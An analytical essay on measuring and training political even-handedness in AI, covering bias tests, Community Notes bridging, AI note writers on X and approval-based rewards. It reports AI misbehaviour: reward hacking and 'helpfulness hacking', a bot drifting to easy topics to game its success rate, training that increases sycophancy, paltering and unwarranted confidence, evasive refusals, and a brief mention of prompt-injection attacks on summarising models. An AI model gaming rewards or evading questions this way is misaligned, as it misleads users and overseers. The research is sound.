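Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposite requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helped equally with both. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic still covers political bias and even-handedness in a later system card, the report it publishes with a new model.

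One of the graded companies designed the test and supplied the grader, so the choice of grader is a concern. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed on 85%. This shows that the models are consistent, but they could share the same blind spot. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when the two models disagreed, it was sometimes because GPT-5 had passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

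Stray and colleagues call the companies' tests proprietary and opaque. That is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and its instructions to the grader. Their stronger objection is that the companies don't ask people on each side what they think of the answers. Each company defines even-handedness in its own written rules, so a reader who distrusts the company has little reason to accept its score.

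The results still overlap somewhat. GPT and Llama were the least even-handed models on Anthropic's test, and their default answers had the widest gaps in the approval study, though the two studies used different versions of GPT. Grok's results show how the approaches differ, since it did almost as well as any model on Anthropic's test but its default answers had the lowest combined approval of the five.

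The standards differ most on refusals. A refusal may show no slant, but it would probably get an OvertonScore near zero, since few people would feel that it represented them. Both companies' tests also count unjustified refusals against a model. Fisher and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that true political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers should approximate it, and they treated refusal as one potentially valid approximation. Under maximum equal approval, whether a refusal wins depends on the raters. It could win only if, whenever one side preferred another answer, the other side preferred the refusal.

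## Training AI systems on cross-partisan approval

Developers can train a chatbot using a score that ranks its finished answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually combines all the raters' preferences into a single score, so an answer can get a high score even if everyone on one side of a dispute rejects it.

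### From ratings to a reward

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a version that rewards cross-partisan agreement. Several of them work on Community Notes at X, including Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter. They call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback, and it has four steps:

1. Collect ratings of many notes, along with an estimate of each rater's viewpoint.
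2. Train a reward model to predict how different types of rater would rate a new note.
3. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept, the score X uses to decide what to publish.
4. Train a language model to write notes with a high expected intercept.

Suppose the reward model predicts that left-leaning raters would give one draft 0.9 and right-leaning raters would give it 0.3, while both groups would give a second draft 0.7. In the simplified case of two equal and opposite sides, the intercept is the midpoint, so the drafts score 0.6 and 0.7 and training favours the second. The calculation uses no information about whether either draft is true, so the second draft would earn the same reward even if it did better because it left out an accurate but unwelcome fact.

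The 2025 paper sets out this method as a research agenda and reports no model trained with it. But De, Bakker and colleagues had already built the first three steps in *Supernotes* (2024). They trained a neural network on 2.1 million Community Notes ratings. Given a post, a note, and a rater's leniency and viewpoint factor, the network estimates how likely that rater is to choose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". To score a draft, the system picks raters at random, simulates their ratings and calculates an intercept from them. On posts outside the training data, the system picked real raters' highest-scored note 70% of the time.

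De and colleagues used the score to choose between drafts, without training the model that wrote them. For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts that merged proposed notes still waiting for enough ratings. The system discarded drafts with slanted language, speculation or new links, then kept the highest-scoring draft that remained. In a test on 100 posts, participants preferred this "Supernote" to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They preferred it to an AI summary chosen without the score only 61.5% of the time, so merging the notes probably accounts for much of the improvement.

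The network learned from helpfulness ratings, which measure endorsement, and the filters checked style and links but not facts, so a Supernote could repeat an error from any of the notes it merged.

Picking the draft with the highest predicted score also tends to make that score too high. Suppose human raters would give each of 100 drafts a score of 0.35, below X's threshold of 0.40, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest prediction will be about 0.475, so that draft will seem to pass when it would actually fail. Training a model on predicted scores repeats this selection many times. Developers therefore need new human ratings to tell whether the notes have improved or the model has only learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

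Li and colleagues' plan would provide those ratings, because people would still rate every note and decide which ones appear. But human raters can also make mistakes. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that seem neutral but aren't accurate. A capable model could also assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. The researchers also worry about bland writing and suggest extra rewards for notes that try a new style or approach.

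### AI note writers on X

AI accounts now write notes on X under rules similar to those for people. X said the bots would have to earn the right to write notes and could later gain or lose privileges, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. Analytics India Magazine reported that each bot must pass an admission threshold and can't rate notes. X limits submissions to 250 requests a day, according to its developer documentation, and accepts only notes that link to a source. Developers can also have a draft evaluated before submitting it, so a bot could keep rewriting a note until the evaluation improves.

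X has since moved closer to the 2025 proposal by training an AI writer on community feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes this "Community Writer". Contributors guide which posts it receives, how its models are trained and what information it uses to write. However, the paper gives little evidence of how much the training helps, because it compares the Community Writer with all other AI writers as a group and doesn't adjust for differences in running costs or in how many posts each writer could choose from.

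The paper credits AI writers with supporting an 86.0% increase in published notes. If AI notes accounted for the whole increase, they would make up about 46% of published notes, but they made up 13.9% between September 2025 and March 2026. Most published AI notes are on posts for which no person had proposed a note, so they seem to add corrections more than replace human ones.

### How AI notes compare with human notes

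The R Street Institute, a think tank that uses its findings to argue against government regulation of content moderation, studied the first seven months of AI notes. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X published 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The rates for AI and human notes were 15.8% and 5.7% on politics, and 13.2% and 7.1% on war and conflict.

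The overall comparison is slightly unfair to people because X never displays notes written to argue that a post needs no correction. These made up 17.6% of the human notes and none of the AI notes. Excluding them raises the human rate to about 10.9%, still well below the AI rate.

R Street also calculates a "verdict success rate", which counts only notes that reached Helpful or Not Helpful status. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes. R Street treats it as a measure of quality, but it covers only about 20% of AI notes and 13% of human ones. It leaves out notes that the algorithm held back because their support came mostly from one side. A writer whose notes often split raters could therefore still have a high verdict success rate.

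Using these rates, R Street projects that X would have published another 6,193 AI notes if raters had fully reviewed 7,040 notes that had too few ratings. The projection assumes that the neglected notes were as good as the ones that got a verdict. Some raters may have skipped them because they thought the posts didn't need a correction. That was the most common complaint about AI notes, given in 50.6% of "not helpful" ratings. One AI note, for example, gave the correct origin of a meme character but did not account for the post being a joke.

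*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of one AI writer on X, found by contrast that a higher share of human notes than AI notes reached Helpful status. The share was 18.02% for the human notes in its sample. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because it submitted its notes later, which left them with fewer ratings, and X's algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. Its success rate of 13.07% was still higher than that of 84.7% of human writers.

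Human notes in the field test succeeded about twice as often as human notes in R Street's data. The field test's human notes may have been on posts where notes do unusually well, so the choice of posts could explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Researchers would need to compare human and AI notes submitted on the same posts at about the same time to isolate the effect of writing quality.

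R Street measured approval and didn't check whether the notes were true. AI notes included more links (2.2 on average, compared with 1.4), and raters who disliked them were less likely to call them biased or speculative. These features could make notes more accurate or only easier to accept.

As AI notes multiply, volunteers may not keep up. R Street suggests adding AI raters, trained on past human ratings to represent different political views and given less weight than people. But a model's prediction that an opponent would approve is weaker evidence than an opponent's actual approval. A model trained on the people who rated the Los Angeles vote-count notes would probably predict another deadlock, even if some of them had since changed their minds. Li and colleagues would instead keep all rating human and use AI to help people check notes, for example by having one model criticise a note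 while another defends it.

### A bot that moved to easier topics

DiResta, who documented the Los Angeles deadlock, later built her own AI note writer for the November 2026 midterms. She describes it in her newsletter, Agents of Influence. The bot looks for posts about American elections that users have requested a note on. Several AI models choose posts, search for evidence, write drafts and check each other's work. DiResta approves each note before the bot submits it.

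Finding evidence was harder than DiResta expected. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so her bot often has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat what officials have already published. Good evidence didn't guarantee publication. When a false claim spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts. The note from DiResta's bot got five ratings, and only about 2% of the others had reached Helpful status when she checked.

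X restricts how many notes a writer can submit if too few of them reach Helpful status. DiResta's bot therefore began to write about health as well, to improve its chances of reaching that status. Its notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, are often rated Helpful. But raters react very badly when it explains that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer.

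A writer can raise its success rate this way without improving any of its notes. Suppose a bot writes 100 election notes, X publishes 7 of them, and the bot needs a success rate of 15% to keep its capacity. If X publishes 39% of notes about scams, as it did in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the bot can meet the requirement by adding 34 scam notes. Its success rate doubles, but readers see no more election notes. Once the bot reaches its daily limit, each extra scam note replaces an election note.

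Some of this preference for easier topics is deliberate. Li and colleagues suggest that AI writers prioritise posts where a note is likely to pass the bridging algorithm. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes models that direct raters towards the notes most likely to reach Helpful status. This makes sense when raters' time is scarce, but it also directs effort away from disputes in which opponents rarely agree, where a correction may be most needed.

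DiResta's experience is only one case, and AI writers as a group haven't abandoned politics. R Street found that X published AI writers' political notes at nearly three times the human rate. X could reduce the incentive to avoid politics by comparing each writer with others on the same topic. A bot that gets 12% of its election notes published, when 7% is typical, would then rank above one that gets the typical 39% of its scam notes published.

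### Systems that write for agreement

Some researchers have built systems that write statements for a whole group to endorse, instead of corrections to a post. In 2022, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write consensus statements for people with diverse preferences. The Habermas Machine, from 2024, drafts statements from a group's written opinions, and participants then criticise the drafts and vote on them. In both systems, a statement succeeds if people with different opinions accept it, whether or not its factual claims are true.

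Blair and Larson (2025) object in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that when people vote on finished drafts, the result depends too much on the model that wrote them. If every draft omits a minority's main concern, participants can't restore it by voting. Their system therefore factors fairness into its choice of each word.

A separate language model represents each participant, based on that person's stated opinion. At each step, the system takes a few possible next words and calculates how likely each participant's model would be to use them. It searches for a complete statement using this rule:

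chosen statement = the one that maximises the lowest value, across participants, of Σ log pᵢ(word)

Here pᵢ(word) is the probability that participant i's model assigns to a word given the words before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole statement. A statement scores badly if even one participant's model would be very unlikely to write it. This applies the lowest-group rule to individuals instead of groups.

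Blair and Larson report that the search suited the least satisfied participant better than other methods did, including the Habermas Machine. But the calculation represents each participant with a language model, and a statement that the model would probably generate only approximates one that the person would endorse.

The lowest-score rule gives every participant something close to a veto. Blair and Larson also propose a lottery that gives each group influence in proportion to its size. The system chooses a statement at random, with probabilities set so that no group could do better by controlling only its proportional share of the lottery. Suppose 80 people want one statement, 20 want another, and neither group gains anything from the other's choice. The lottery picks the first statement 80% of the time and the second 20%. This is a reasonable way to share influence over a question of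 values, but it could be a serious mistake on a factual question, because a falsehood believed by the 20 people would become the group's statement one time in five.

A model that writes from people's submitted opinions can also be manipulated. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied attacks in which someone adds instructions for the model to their text to make it amplify one view or change the consensus. Such an attack can work without persuading any other participant because it targets the system that summarises their opinions.

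### Rewarding equal treatment instead of approval

Developers can also train a model to be politically balanced without asking opposed groups what they think. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a model for treating the two sides alike, using AI judges instead of human groups. They call the 2022 consensus model the closest earlier method to theirs.

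The test uses 50 pairs of matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. The model argues for and against each subject. One AI judge compares the two replies for differences in framing, and another scores how helpful each reply is. A model that answered every request with the same cautious overview would score well on framing but badly on helpfulness, while one that wrote enthusiastic propaganda for whichever side the user named would score well on helpfulness but badly on framing.

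The training reward worked differently from the test. For each topic, the researchers generated a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one. An AI judge then placed the model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and the reward was highest at 3. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer with no useful content earned nothing. For a second set of prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

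Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Its consistent framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. It beat every leading model in the comparison on both measures. But the test judge and the training judge used the same list of manipulation techniques, which gave the trained model an advantage. On Anthropic's even-handedness questions, a more independent check, the model's score rose from 82% to 98%.

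The model is trained to treat both sides equally, which doesn't guarantee that its answers are true or that either side will approve of them. It could annoy both sides or make equally false claims about each. If the left-leaning reference answer is mild and the right-leaning one is extreme, the midpoint between them will lean right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit this kind of bias.

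Consistency training has a clear advantage over approval because no group can veto an answer or organise its members to downvote it. But it could still mishandle the Los Angeles rumour, because a midpoint between the claim that Pratt gained votes in every update and the claim that he gained none in one of them would be false. The researchers say that their method affects only contested framing and preserves consensus positions. Someone still has to decide which claims are contested, and a widely believed rumour could make a settled fact look contested.

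### Agreement as a reward in mathematics

Researchers can use maths problems to test whether agreement can replace correct answers in training, because they can check the results. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a small language model write eight solutions to each of 6,000 school maths problems. Three other models, trained independently by different organisations, also answered the problems. Liu then fine-tuned the small model on its solutions whose final answers matched the other models' consensus, using up to two per problem.

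Liu then repeated the training with two other rules. One kept solutions that matched the small model's own most common answer, and the other kept those that matched the answer key. The table shows how much each rule improved accuracy on MATH-500, a separate set of 500 problems. It also shows the results for a larger model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

| What a solution had to match | Gain, 1.5B model | Gain, 7B model |
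|---|---|---|
| The model's own most common answer | 1.5 points | 9.0 points |
| The consensus of other models | 4.5 points | 8.5 points |
| The answer key | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |

For the smaller model, training on consensus among different models gave most of the benefit of training on true labels, while training on self-agreement gave little. A weak model often repeats its own mistakes, so self-agreement trains it on those mistakes. The larger model repeated fewer mistakes, so self-agreement worked about as well as consensus.

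Liu ran each version only once, and one point on this test is just five problems, so the small differences may be chance. The benefit was also uneven. After training on other models' consensus, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the type of school maths problem it had trained on.

Consensus works in mathematics because solvers who make mistakes usually give different wrong answers. Suppose two solvers are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will both be right 36% of the time and both be wrong 16% of the time. If ten wrong answers are equally likely, they will choose the same wrong one only 1.6% of the time, so about 96% of their shared answers will be correct. If the question has only two possible answers, they will agree whenever they are both wrong, and only 69% of their shared answers will be correct. Many partisan disputes have only two possible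 answers, such as whether Pratt gained votes in an update.

Even independently trained models share some mistakes. In another of Liu's tests, when four large models all gave the same answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The GPQA figure comes from 26 unanimous answers, six of which were marked wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct but in an unexpected format. In the other four, the models had made the same assumption or omission. For example, they all gave energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

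Partisan raters might have an advantage over models here because they have opposing political leanings, while models trained on similar data don't. But opposing leanings don't protect against mistakes that both sides share, as the Iraq case showed.

In Liu's experiment, the other models solved each problem without seeing the trained model's answer, so it couldn't earn a reward by persuading them. Community Notes raters, however, read the note before they judge it. A model can earn their approval by finding better evidence, but also by wording a weak claim more persuasively or leaving out whatever one side dislikes. If the raters had to answer the factual question before seeing the note, the reward would be closer to Liu's, but most people would know too little about a new rumour to answer.

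Liu could also use the answer key to measure what the model gained from agreement. Developers who train on cross-partisan approval need a similar check, which they could build for some claims from official records or later events. They could train one note-writing model on predicted approval and another on whether records confirmed its claims, then compare how many errors each made on new claims. A higher publication rate for the first model wouldn't show that its notes were more accurate, because it was trained to win approval.

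## Vague and evasive answers as a way to win approval

An AI note writer can raise its approval by choosing easier topics, but a chatbot has to answer whatever question it gets, so it mainly controls the wording. If developers reward it for pleasing both sides, training may favour answers that give either side very little to dislike.

How serious this problem is depends on what raters respond to. The palatability of an answer is how acceptable it feels to a group, whether or not it is true. Accuracy can make an answer more palatable, but so can a polite tone, a familiar argument or leaving out an unwelcome fact. An approval rating combines all of these effects in one number.

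### What raters judge when they approve

Research on how people judge news suggests that asking raters a narrower question, such as whether an answer is accurate, wouldn't fully separate an answer's truth from its appeal. Stray and colleagues cite studies from 1988 and 2015 in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and objectivity mostly rose and fell together, so a single factor, the reader's overall impression, predicted most of them. Some later scales do separate trust in a report's accuracy from trust in its choice of topics and facts, but the ratings on those scales still share a general factor.

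Participants in the approval study showed the same pattern. They rated whether each answer summarised the issue well, was fair, included their view, or was biased against their view, and whether they approved of it. All five ratings correlated, as did two more about trusting the AI and using it again. Stray and colleagues conclude that the questions measure one stable thing, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval. They didn't ask about accuracy, so they rely on the older news research for their claim about it.

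Allen and colleagues asked participants to rate whether the event in each article had happened and whether the article was true, accurate, reliable, trustworthy, objective and unbiased. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of ratings moves together, was 0.96 out of 1 for these seven ratings, which implies an average correlation of about 0.77 between any two. A developer who replaced "Is this unbiased?" with "Is this accurate?" would therefore get a similar ranking of articles.

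The ratings could move together because people call an article accurate when they like it, or because they like it when it is accurate. Both probably happen. The combined ratings came close to matching fact-checkers, so they must contain information about truth. Many people can also tell accuracy and agreement apart, since the two were only moderately correlated in Twitter's surveys.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people each rate 18 chatbot responses. Some were correct, some were false and, in four of the five groups, some were refusals. Participants recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones, but were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Asking people about accuracy as well as satisfaction can therefore provide extra information. However, the researchers left out polarising subjects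 such as politics, where people may find it harder to call an answer accurate if they dislike it.

### Why selection makes approval a worse guide

Approval may be a poor sign of accuracy among answers that a model produced to win approval, even if it is a fair sign among ordinary answers. A writer who needs a higher rating can make an answer more accurate or more agreeable, and will tend to choose whichever is easier. A measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, a pattern often called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart.

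A crowd that rates a fixed claim can only accept or reject it, while a model can try hundreds of wordings, including some that make no claim. Studies of crowd accuracy don't test for this. Allen and colleagues dropped 299 of the 796 articles Facebook gave them because the headline and opening contained no factual claim. That was sensible for a study of fact-checking, but it removed the kind of text a model could use to avoid objections.

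Suppose a candidate wins an election by 12,000 votes, and a full recount finds 40 invalid ballots. Officials certify the result. Side 1 supports the winner and side 2 supports the loser. A user asks a chatbot whether fraud changed the result, and the chatbot could give one of three answers:

- Precise and true: "No. The recount found 40 invalid ballots, and the margin was 12,000 votes."
- Vague: "Many people have raised concerns, and fair elections matter to everyone."
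- False: "Yes. Fraud gave the winner enough votes to change the result."

The table gives invented approval scores for each answer.

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Average | Lowest group | Product | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise and true | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.285 | 0.65 |
| Vague | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| False | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.75 |

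All three answers are on the Pareto frontier, so maximum equal approval picks the vague one, which has the smallest gap in approval between groups. The lowest-group rule and the product rule also pick the vague answer, and only the plain average picks the true one.

Switching to the average wouldn't solve the problem. The true answer would win by 0.025, and would lose if side 1's approval fell below 0.90. The average also favours any answer that one side loves, true or false. If the false answer had scored 0.35 and 0.95, its average of 0.65 would have beaten both others.

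The rules also differ in how unpopular a vague answer can be and still beat the precise one. If both sides rate the vague answer equally, it needs a rating above 0.625 under the average and above about 0.53 under the product. Under the lowest-group rule or maximum equal approval, it needs only a little more than 0.30. That is below neutral on the approval study's scale, so these two rules could choose an answer that both sides dislike.

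Searching through more drafts makes this outcome more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a related problem, in which training on human preferences makes models agree more often with users' false beliefs. They prove a result that applies to any unwanted trait when a system writes N drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward:

increase in the trait's frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

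Here g is 1 if a draft has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and U is the share of the model's drafts that score no higher than that draft. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when drafts with the trait tend to have high scores. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are vague and they always outscore the rest. If the system keeps the best of 10 drafts, it will choose a vague one 65% of the time. With 50 drafts, that rises to 99.5%.

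The formula also implies that a longer search would make vague drafts rarer if they usually scored badly, because the covariance would then be negative. If the model never wrote vague drafts, selection couldn't introduce them. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement with the user and that optimising for those rewards changed the models' behaviour. But they didn't test whether vague answers earn high rewards.

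A longer search can also find better ways to tell the truth. The chatbot might answer, "The recount did find 40 invalid ballots, and it's reasonable to ask how that happened. The margin was 12,000, so they didn't change the result." Suppose this answer scores 0.90 with side 1 and 0.50 with side 2. The average and the product rule would now select it, while the lowest-group rule and maximum equal approval would still select the vague answer. If side 2's score rose above 0.60, all four rules would select the tactful answer, because both sides would prefer it to the vague one. The danger is therefore greatest when no tactful wording can make an unwelcome fact as acceptable as a vague answer.

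### Uncertainty and evasion

Not every cautious answer is an evasion. The table shows four replies to the question of whether fraud changed the result.

| Type | Sample answer | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted uncertainty | "Investigators don't know who cast the 40 invalid ballots, but 40 votes couldn't have changed the result." | What people know and what they don't |
| Omission | "The recount found invalid ballots." | A true fact, without the margin that gives it meaning |
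| False balance | "Some people say fraud changed the result, and others say it didn't." | That people disagree, but not that the evidence is one-sided |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss disputed elections." | Nothing about the election |

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the answer would have to change if the facts were different. If the recount had found 20,000 invalid ballots, the first answer would be false, but the other three and the vague answer from the earlier example could stay as they are. If a writer would give the same answer whether or not fraud had changed the result, that answer is no evidence either way.

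Whether a two-sided answer is false balance also depends on the question. "Some people favour it, and others don't" is a fair start to an answer about whether voters should have to show identification, because that is partly a question of values, but it is misleading as an answer about the result of a recount. A developer who rewards two-sided answers on policy questions may therefore also encourage them on factual questions, where they are wrong.

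A chatbot can also evade by leaving a false premise unchallenged. If a user asks why officials hid the fraud that changed an election result, the chatbot might explain how recounts work without mentioning that no such fraud occurred. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of direct and loaded political questions, found that models' tendency to accept or reject such premises partly matched the way people avoid embarrassing one another. It warns that users may assume a model shares their false belief if the model doesn't challenge it.

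### What preference training has produced

There is some evidence that training on approval makes political answers vaguer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared small Llama models before and after training on user satisfaction. On political prompts, the training increased "weasel words" (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) by about 9.8% and fluent but empty language by about 6.1%.

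The researchers also tested five larger models, all now old, on political opinion prompts. Weasel words appeared in 36% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83% of answers from GPT-4o-mini. Many of those prompts had no single correct answer, so phrases like "some people believe" may have been appropriate. It is more worrying that GPT-4o-mini used weasel words in 91% of its answers to questions that promoted conspiracy theories in bad faith. All these percentages are uncertain because an AI judge did the labelling, and when people labelled the same kinds of text, they agreed only slightly more often than chance.

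In another result from the same study, however, training on satisfaction made the model less cautious and more often unjustifiably confident. In a simulated shop, the researchers sometimes didn't tell the model whether a product had the feature a customer wanted. The model acknowledged that it didn't know in 62.3% of these cases before training, but in only 9.7% afterwards. The share of cases in which it claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that preference training rewards an impression of reliability and penalises hedging.

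The two results may differ because of who was judging. A shopper who hopes for a "yes" is pleased to get one, and nobody else has to approve. In a partisan dispute, a confident claim that pleases one side usually annoys the other. Requiring approval from both sides should therefore discourage overclaiming and flattery, but vague wording could still avoid objections. This is an inference, because Liang and colleagues trained their models on individual users' satisfaction.

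Omission may also do more harm than visible hedging, because people can notice a weak claim such as "may help in some cases" but not a fact the assistant left out. Liang and colleagues measured how each kind of misleading language affected people's purchases. After training, the most harmful kind was "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Its estimated harm had nearly doubled, while vague qualifiers no longer had a significant harmful effect.

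Research on how people rate hedged answers is mixed. Nahar and colleagues cite one study in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's confidence in an AI system and their reliance on it. They cite another in which people didn't necessarily react badly to advisers who expressed uncertainty. Lower reliance may be the right response to a doubtful answer, so it doesn't prove that people dislike honest uncertainty.

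### Evidence that empty answers lose approval

Refusing to answer is a poor way to win approval. Nahar and colleagues found that refusals satisfied participants less than false answers did. Giving a reason, such as conflicting information, helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Participants also didn't rate the answers of a system that sometimes refused as more accurate than those of a system that never did. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) likewise found that people rated refusals well below full answers, although an explanation narrowed the gap.

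These studies compare refusals with answers that people had no partisan reason to dislike. A supporter of the losing candidate might prefer a refusal to being told that the count was sound. If refusals scored 0.35 with both sides, they would be very unpopular but would still beat the precise answer under the lowest-group rule.

In the approval study, 20% of people who disliked a balanced answer called it vague, confusing or otherwise unclear, compared with 10% of people who disliked a default answer. The shares who called the answer generic were 18% for balanced answers and 15% for default ones, and the shares who complained of false balance were 10% and 6%. This suggests that readers mark balanced answers down for saying too little.

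But Stray and colleagues found that only 4% of balanced answers got a very low rating, compared with 7% of default answers. As a share of all ratings, complaints of false balance were about 0.4% for both types, and complaints about clarity were about 0.8% for balanced answers and 0.7% for default ones. These low numbers are weak evidence that readers would punish vagueness. They are also weak evidence that readers would tolerate false balance about facts, because the questions were about values and the answers gave real arguments for each side.

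Some readers want an answer to commit to a position. Among people who liked a default answer, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned position instead of equivocating. Only 9% of people who liked a balanced answer said something similar, which is unsurprising because the balanced answers were written under instructions not to take a side.

Stray and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect vague answers to fail. They predict that people will reject weak or incomplete arguments for their own side, so a writer who wants approval from both sides has to present both cases well. This is plausible for a dispute about carbon taxes, where each side has good arguments, but less so for the recount, because side 2 has no strong true argument that fraud changed the result. A vague answer may be the most favourable reply that side can get without a falsehood.

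The hostile media effect, which the researchers also cite, makes vagueness more attractive. People with strong opinions tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, so a strong argument for one side can lower the rating the other side gives, even when the argument is fair. A writer could reduce both sides' objections by weakening both arguments.

The approval study included no deliberately vague answers or refusals, so it doesn't show how they would score. A direct test would ask people on each side to rate precise, vague and falsely balanced answers, and refusals, to the same factual questions. It would need some questions with answers unwelcome to the left and some with answers unwelcome to the right, because a vague answer mainly appeals to the side that the facts don't support.

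### An accuracy check that approval cannot override

Developers could check answers for accuracy and discard any that fail before comparing the rest by approval. In the election example, this would remove the false answer but leave the vague one, which contains no false claim. To remove the vague answer too, the check would have to require certain facts, such as the margin and the number of invalid ballots. Approval would then decide only between precise answers.

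Someone would have to decide which facts are required, as with overriding a partisan veto. The recount makes this fairly easy here, but people would argue about the list in a dispute with incomplete records.

A different approach makes accuracy one part of a larger score. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's written principles for Claude into 329 criteria, including accuracy and overstated certainty. AI judges score an answer on each relevant criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Developers can then see how much each criterion counts and adjust its weight.

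A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose the reward for the election answers is the approval of the less favourable side plus a bonus for including the required facts. The precise answer beats the current vague one if the bonus is more than 0.30. But if training produced a vague answer that both sides rated at 1.00, the bonus would have to be more than 0.70. A strict requirement avoids this problem, but then approval ratings can't correct the checker's mistakes. If the required list contained an error, answers would have to include it however strongly raters disapproved.

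Scoring liberal and conservative arguments separately, as Gaebler and colleagues do, helps distinguish a balanced answer from an empty one. An answer that develops both sides' arguments gets a different result from one that develops neither, whereas both answers could fall in the middle of a single left-to-right scale.

The researchers also test for flattery by having an AI judge compare the model's answer with new answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion. If the substance changes, the model was probably responding to the opinion. Models that the researchers trained with a penalty for this behaviour were much less sensitive to what users believed.

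A similar comparison could detect vagueness. Developers could give a chatbot two invented sets of election records, one in which fraud changed the result and one in which it didn't, and ask the same question about each. If the two answers were nearly identical, a reader couldn't learn from either one what the records showed. No one would have to judge which phrases were too vague, and the test would also detect omissions. However, a chatbot could pass it and still be evasive about real elections.

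### Scoring how specific an answer is

Developers could also train software to recognise evasive answers and lower their reward. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a competition to detect evasion in answers from American presidential interviews between 2006 and 2023. The organisers used nine labels in three groups: clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) defines one label, "general", as covering answers that lack "the requested specificity". Other labels cover dodging the question, changing the subject and giving only part of the information.

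A confident tone can lead these classifiers to label a vague answer as clear. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) gives an example from June 2006, when an interviewer asked for a specific target for reducing violence and got the reply "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier labeled this a clear reply. It also wrongly labeled some short, blunt answers as ambivalent. If developers used such a classifier as a reward, a chatbot could raise its score by making vague answers sound firm.

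Penalising every non-answer would also penalise honest admissions of ignorance. The competition classes "claims ignorance" as a clear non-reply, so a chatbot would be penalised for saying "Nobody knows yet" even when that was the correct answer. A developer would need to know whether the evidence was available before penalising uncertainty.

Specificity can't replace accuracy either. "Fraud gave the winner 15,000 votes" is more specific than the original false answer and just as wrong. Liang and colleagues' shop experiment shows that training can easily replace an honest admission of ignorance with a specific, unsupported claim. A specificity score is therefore safe only for answers that have already passed an accuracy check.

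Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction for flattery. They lower the reward when an answer agrees with the user, by just enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common during training. Developers could penalise vagueness in the same way. But this would only keep vagueness from increasing, so a model that was already vague about politics could remain so.

### Asking for approval only of the framing

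Another option is to settle the facts first and ask the two sides only how to present them. Reviewers would list what the records establish about the recount, and the model would write several answers that all included the 40 invalid ballots, the 12,000-vote margin and the conclusion that fraud didn't change the result. Raters from both sides would then choose among those answers, so raters from Side 2 could reject a version that mocked people for asking but couldn't remove the margin.

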